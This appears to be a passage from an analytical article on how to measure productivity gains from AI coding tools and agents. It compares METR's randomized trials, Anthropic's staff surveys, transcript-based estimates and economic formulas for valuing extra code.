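The same study shows why random assignment matters. Researchers who had already chosen to use agents produced more research than those who hadn't, but giving researchers access at random has so far produced no such increase in papers. This suggests that at least part of the difference came from which researchers chose to use agents.

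Other trials have looked at drawbacks that may appear only after a task is finished. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small web game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, general snippets. Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they understood their code much less. When all the students then extended their own games with only the chatbot, those who had used the agent were no faster and only slightly more accurate.

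This fits with Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), which reports a randomized trial with 52 developers. AI assistance lowered their scores on a comprehension test, except when they used it to get explanations rather than to do the work for them. If developers later need longer to change code they don't understand, measuring only the time spent on the original task overstates AI's benefit.

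However, using AI may not make code harder for the next developer to work on. Borg (2025) describes an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application with AI, and others did so without it. New participants were then randomly given one of these versions to develop further without AI. The researchers found no significant difference in how easily they could develop the AI-assisted and unassisted versions.

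## Why the results differ: choice of tasks, skill with the tools and the value of extra work

### Giving AI the right tasks

Anthropic's staff reported gains in the same year that METR measured a slowdown, and Anthropic suggests that its staff had learned which work to give Claude. METR linked the slowdown partly to large codebases and to knowledge that developers had never written down. Anthropic's engineers said they usually do work involving such things themselves. They give Claude tasks that are easy to check, self-contained or boring, and code that doesn't have to be good. One explained that Claude starts without any information about how the team's code works, so doing the job by hand can be better than perfecting the prompt.

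Choosing which tasks to do with AI can determine whether it saves time overall. Suppose a developer has two 90-minute tasks, and AI would cut one to 45 minutes but stretch the other to 150. Using AI for both would take 195 minutes, 8% longer than the 180 minutes needed without it, while using it only for the first would take 135 minutes, a saving of 25%.

But METR's developers could also choose whether to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed. If they had judged this well, they would have dropped AI wherever it slowed them down, and the worst possible result would have been no change. Becker and colleagues found that the developers went without AI in only 16% of the AI-allowed tasks that had usable recordings. Task choice can therefore explain the slowdown only if the developers misjudged where AI would help.

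Anthropic's staff may be better judges of when to use AI, but the evidence for this is their own reports, and METR's developers also believed that AI had made them faster. The staff weren't very selective, either. Some told Anthropic that they used Claude Code for all their coding, or always let Claude try a problem first. They also disagreed about whether to use it on code they knew well, where it helps less but its mistakes are easier to spot.

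The trial may have encouraged poor choices, since several developers said taking part led them to overuse AI. According to *Not So Fast* (Newman, 2025), developers who said they were using AI as normal completed only 70 of the 246 tasks. Developers who were experimenting with AI or using it as much as possible completed the rest. AI slowed the normal users down less, but it still didn't speed them up.

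A more convincing version of the argument is that the two groups have different work to do. METR's developers submitted bug fixes and new features for mature projects they knew well. An Anthropic engineer's week may also include throwaway research code, charts and unfamiliar systems. Newman, who reviewed METR's paper before publication, believes both the slowdown and at least some of the stories from AI companies of huge gains. He points out that AI is much better suited to a small training experiment or a new button for a chatbot than to a million lines of old code with strict style rules. This explanation doesn't require Anthropic's staff to be unusually good at choosing tasks, but it doesn't show how large their gains are either. Newman also notes that not everyone at AI companies reports much benefit.

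### Skill and newer tools

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, suspected a steep learning curve. More than half of METR's developers had never used Cursor, so the trial may mainly have measured how they worked while learning it. The one developer listed as having more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor was faster with AI.

METR's data give this theory little support. The slowdown did not clearly shrink over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. After publication, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. Adding their tasks to the most experienced group lowers its estimated speedup from about 25% to about zero, though a group of two is too small to settle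 the question.

Nate Rush, who led the trial with Joel Becker, replied to Willison that earlier studies had found speedups among developers who had no more experience with their tools than those in METR's trial. He also saw a problem with testing very experienced users. If they have become worse at programming without AI, a trial will show a larger speedup even though they are no faster with AI than before. Rush accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, which the trial couldn't test. Willison agreed that no single cause was likely to explain the result, but thought the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects stood out among the possible causes.

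Quentin Anthony, one of the 16 developers, cut his completion time by 38% with AI, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025). He blames the general slowdown on developers treating language models "more like a magic bullet" than a tool. His own result is weak evidence for this. The developers completed about 15 tasks each, roughly half of them with AI, so chance could have strongly affected any one person's figure.

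Better tools probably explain more of the difference than practice does. Newman says none of the developers in the trial had yet adopted coding agents such as Claude Code, which Anthropic's staff were using heavily by August 2025. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet without human help could often write the core of a requested change in several of the trial's projects. The agents typically left out documentation, tests or required formatting, but later models could plausibly do more of the work.

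In early 2026, METR's own studies produced speedup factors as high as 13 and value gains as low as 1.4. Much of that difference comes from which tasks the researchers counted. Newer tools can't explain it, because the estimates are from the same period.

### The old day's work and the new day's work

In METR's example, a researcher who split the day equally between coding and meetings, and coded four times faster with AI, had an overall speedup factor of 2.5. That figure counts the work of a day with AI. The work of a day before AI gives a lower one:

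| Work counted | Time without AI | Time with AI | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old day's work | 4 h coding + 4 h meetings = 8 h | 1 h + 4 h = 5 h | 1.6 |
| The new day's work | 16 h coding + 4 h meetings = 20 h | 4 h + 4 h = 8 h | 2.5 |

Both factors are correct, but METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) implies that the gain in value should lie between them. The 1.6 understates that gain because it ignores the benefit of doing more of the work that AI has made faster. The 2.5 overstates it because it values all the extra code at the time it would have taken without AI, and the researcher had never thought the code worth that much time.

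To get an exact figure, we have to assume how the value of code depends on the other work. For illustration, METR multiplies the amounts of two kinds of work and takes the square root. Here that gives √(4 × 4) = 4 for the old day and √(16 × 4) = 8 for the new one, so the value doubles.

The reasoning comes from economists' work on the cost of living. If computers become cheap and a family buys five, valuing all five at the old price exaggerates how much better off the family is. The reasoning assumes that people know how AI affects their work and divide their time accordingly. The developers in METR's first trial didn't know, and METR warns that such mistakes could even reverse the order of the three figures.

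The new day's factor is most misleading for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe how one of them began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Work that would have taken months now took minutes. But he had built almost no apps before, which suggests they were never worth much to him compared with the time they would have taken.

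Anthropic's staff do a good deal of extra work too. In the 2025 survey, they estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have happened otherwise, which Anthropic defined as work that "no one would have done" if Claude hadn't. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Staff used Claude in 59% of their work, so the extra tasks made up about 16% of everything they did. If a 50% productivity boost means 150 units of work instead of 100, about 24 of those units are extra tasks. If these were worthless, the boost would shrink from 50% to 26%. (This treats the survey averages as one typical employee and the percentages as shares of output.)

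The extra work still has some value. Staff mentioned tests, documentation and small tools that speed up other jobs, and one researcher ran many copies of Claude to explore different approaches to a problem. Counting only the most valuable extra tasks would put the boost between 26% and 50%. Task substitution can therefore shrink the gain that staff reported, but it can't turn it into a slowdown.

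METR thinks that substitution also inflates Anthropic's economy-wide estimate. At its core is a short calculation. People regularly use Claude for tasks that account for about 11% of US wages, and the estimated 80% time saving makes those tasks five times faster:

0.11 × ln(5) ≈ 0.177

That is a gain of nearly 18%, or about 1.8 percentage points a year over a decade. This result isn't necessarily cautious, even though the 11% reflects how people divided their work before AI, because each O*NET task covers many different jobs. Someone who has Claude translate emails they would once have ignored may save 80% of the time on each email, but that doesn't mean a professional translator can get through their old workload five times faster. METR argues that with enough substitution of this kind, even very large time savings in the chats could come with only a tiny gain in value.

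### METR's test of the transcript method

METR encountered the same problem in the transcript study of its own staff. GPT-4o condensed the Claude Code transcripts, and GPT-5 then estimated how long the work would have taken an experienced engineer who knew the project.

Anthropic took the median estimate for each type of task, while METR added up each person's hours over a day, counting time in parallel sessions only once. METR was also stricter about failed attempts, which added to the time with AI but did not count as work done. It told GPT-5 to ignore time spent setting up agents or fixing trivial bugs the agents had introduced.

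METR treats the speedup factors, about 1.5 to 13, as a soft upper limit on the real gain, partly because the staff took on extra tasks. In a sample of eight code changes by one person, work that this person wouldn't otherwise have done made up about 47% of the estimated time the changes would have taken without AI. If that work had no value, a speedup factor of 4 would fall to about 2.1.

To check GPT-5's estimates, METR compared them with 34 estimates made by people. Four staff members made 26 of these from their own transcripts, and one made the other eight from code changes and task descriptions. On average, GPT-5 came within a factor of two or three of the human estimate. The correlation, calculated on logarithms, was 0.83, compared with 0.46 for Claude in Anthropic's test on software tickets. But GPT-5 had a record of the finished work, whereas Claude saw only a title and description.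 Nobody had timed METR's 34 pieces of work without AI, so GPT-5 and the staff could be wrong in the same direction.

When the estimates differed, GPT-5's was usually longer. Several staff members also estimated their own speedup for a few days, and every estimate was lower than the figure from their transcripts. If people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, this suggests the transcript method overestimates it even more, though METR's staff may have been unusually cautious.

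Trials can understate the gains from AI. METR's first trial measured time per task, and METR thinks this design may miss gains from working on several tasks at once. The person with the highest factor ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one.

METR proposes testing the transcript method against a randomized trial. Researchers could estimate the speedup from transcripts of the tasks done with AI and compare it with the speedup the trial measures. They would then know how much to discount transcript estimates elsewhere. But the trial requires people who will work without AI, and the transcript method was meant to avoid needing them.

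Epoch AI, a research organization, also used language models to judge how much effort engineers' work with the coding agent Codex would have taken without AI. It too calls its result an upper bound, because the engineers would have built less or built something different without AI.

### Asking about speed and value separately

In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, the median speed gain was 3 times, while the median value gain was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on which of three questions METR used. METR expected this pattern if people were spending some of their time on quick but less valuable tasks.

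The size of the value gain is less certain than the gap. METR asked people how long they would take to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and what fraction of the value they could deliver without it. The answers should have matched, since someone who needs twice as long should deliver half as much in a month, but they differed noticeably. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, so the sample may also overrepresent enthusiasts.

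METR looked more closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. A third did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as an increase in output than in value.

Respondents also recalled a median value gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. Both results could be right, because the respondents and the trial's participants were different people doing different work. But the recalled gain is weak evidence because it relies on memories from a year earlier.

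METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about the value of employees' work, because they may judge it more objectively than the employees do.

### What eight times the code is worth

In July 2026, Kwa tried to work out what Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code implies for its research. He used a standard economic formula in which output depends on code and on everything else researchers do, such as planning experiments and writing:

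research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If they produce 8 times as much code and do the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of 8^β. Kwa assumes that coding took half their time, which gives √8, or about 2.8. The same reasoning gave a twofold gain in value for the researcher who produced four times as much code.

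The formula also assumes that code can partly replace other work. Kwa found that varying how easily it can do so changes the estimated gain only slightly, to between 2.75 and 2.91. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will move on to other work as coding gets faster. Producing eight times the code then implies that they code about 23 times faster but for only 17% of their time. If code is a good substitute, they might code for 83% of their time and be only about 5 times faster.

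The result is much more sensitive to the share of time spent coding and to how much of the new code is useful:

| Assumption | Increase in useful code | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|
| Coding took half the time and all code is equally useful | 8x | 2.8x |
| Coding took only 30% of the time | 8x | 1.9x |
| Coding took 70% of the time | 8x | 4.3x |
| AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function | 4.4x | 2.1x |
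| AI uses 1.5 times as many lines, and half the code is worthless | 2.7x | 1.6x |

The 1.83 estimate comes from ten developers in METR's first trial, and the true value for them could be anywhere from 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of Anthropic's increase. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level, and that figure then rose to 5.8 times in early 2026 and later to 8 times.

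Low-value code is harder to rule out. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check and to build a web page showing how the tasks in a project depend on each other. Researchers may also spend more time on code than is good for their research because coding with AI is fun.

Kwa's assumption that other work stays the same could be wrong in either direction. If AI also let researchers do 1.3 times as much of that other work, the 2.8 would become 3.2. But extra code can create work for other people. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but software output didn't rise to match. When firms used agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

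After weighing these objections, Kwa makes a central guess that coding agents multiply researchers' output at Anthropic by about 2.5. AI progress may speed up by less, because it also depends on computing power. Using a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa calculates that even a 2.8-fold increase in researchers' output would make progress only about 1.8 times as fast. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that AI's effect was "well short of" doubling its pace.

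METR later estimated that the pace had roughly doubled by October, and Lorica reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, that also implies a speedup of about 1.8 times from AI. But the match may be a coincidence, because METR's estimate falls from 2 to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so METR couldn't publish it.

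Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, agrees that researchers could be producing twice as much, but thinks Kwa's calculation relies too heavily on one measure. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much useful code. Kwa's formula would then put output at about 1.6 times its earlier level, close to the 1.5 times that Anthropic's staff reported in 2025.
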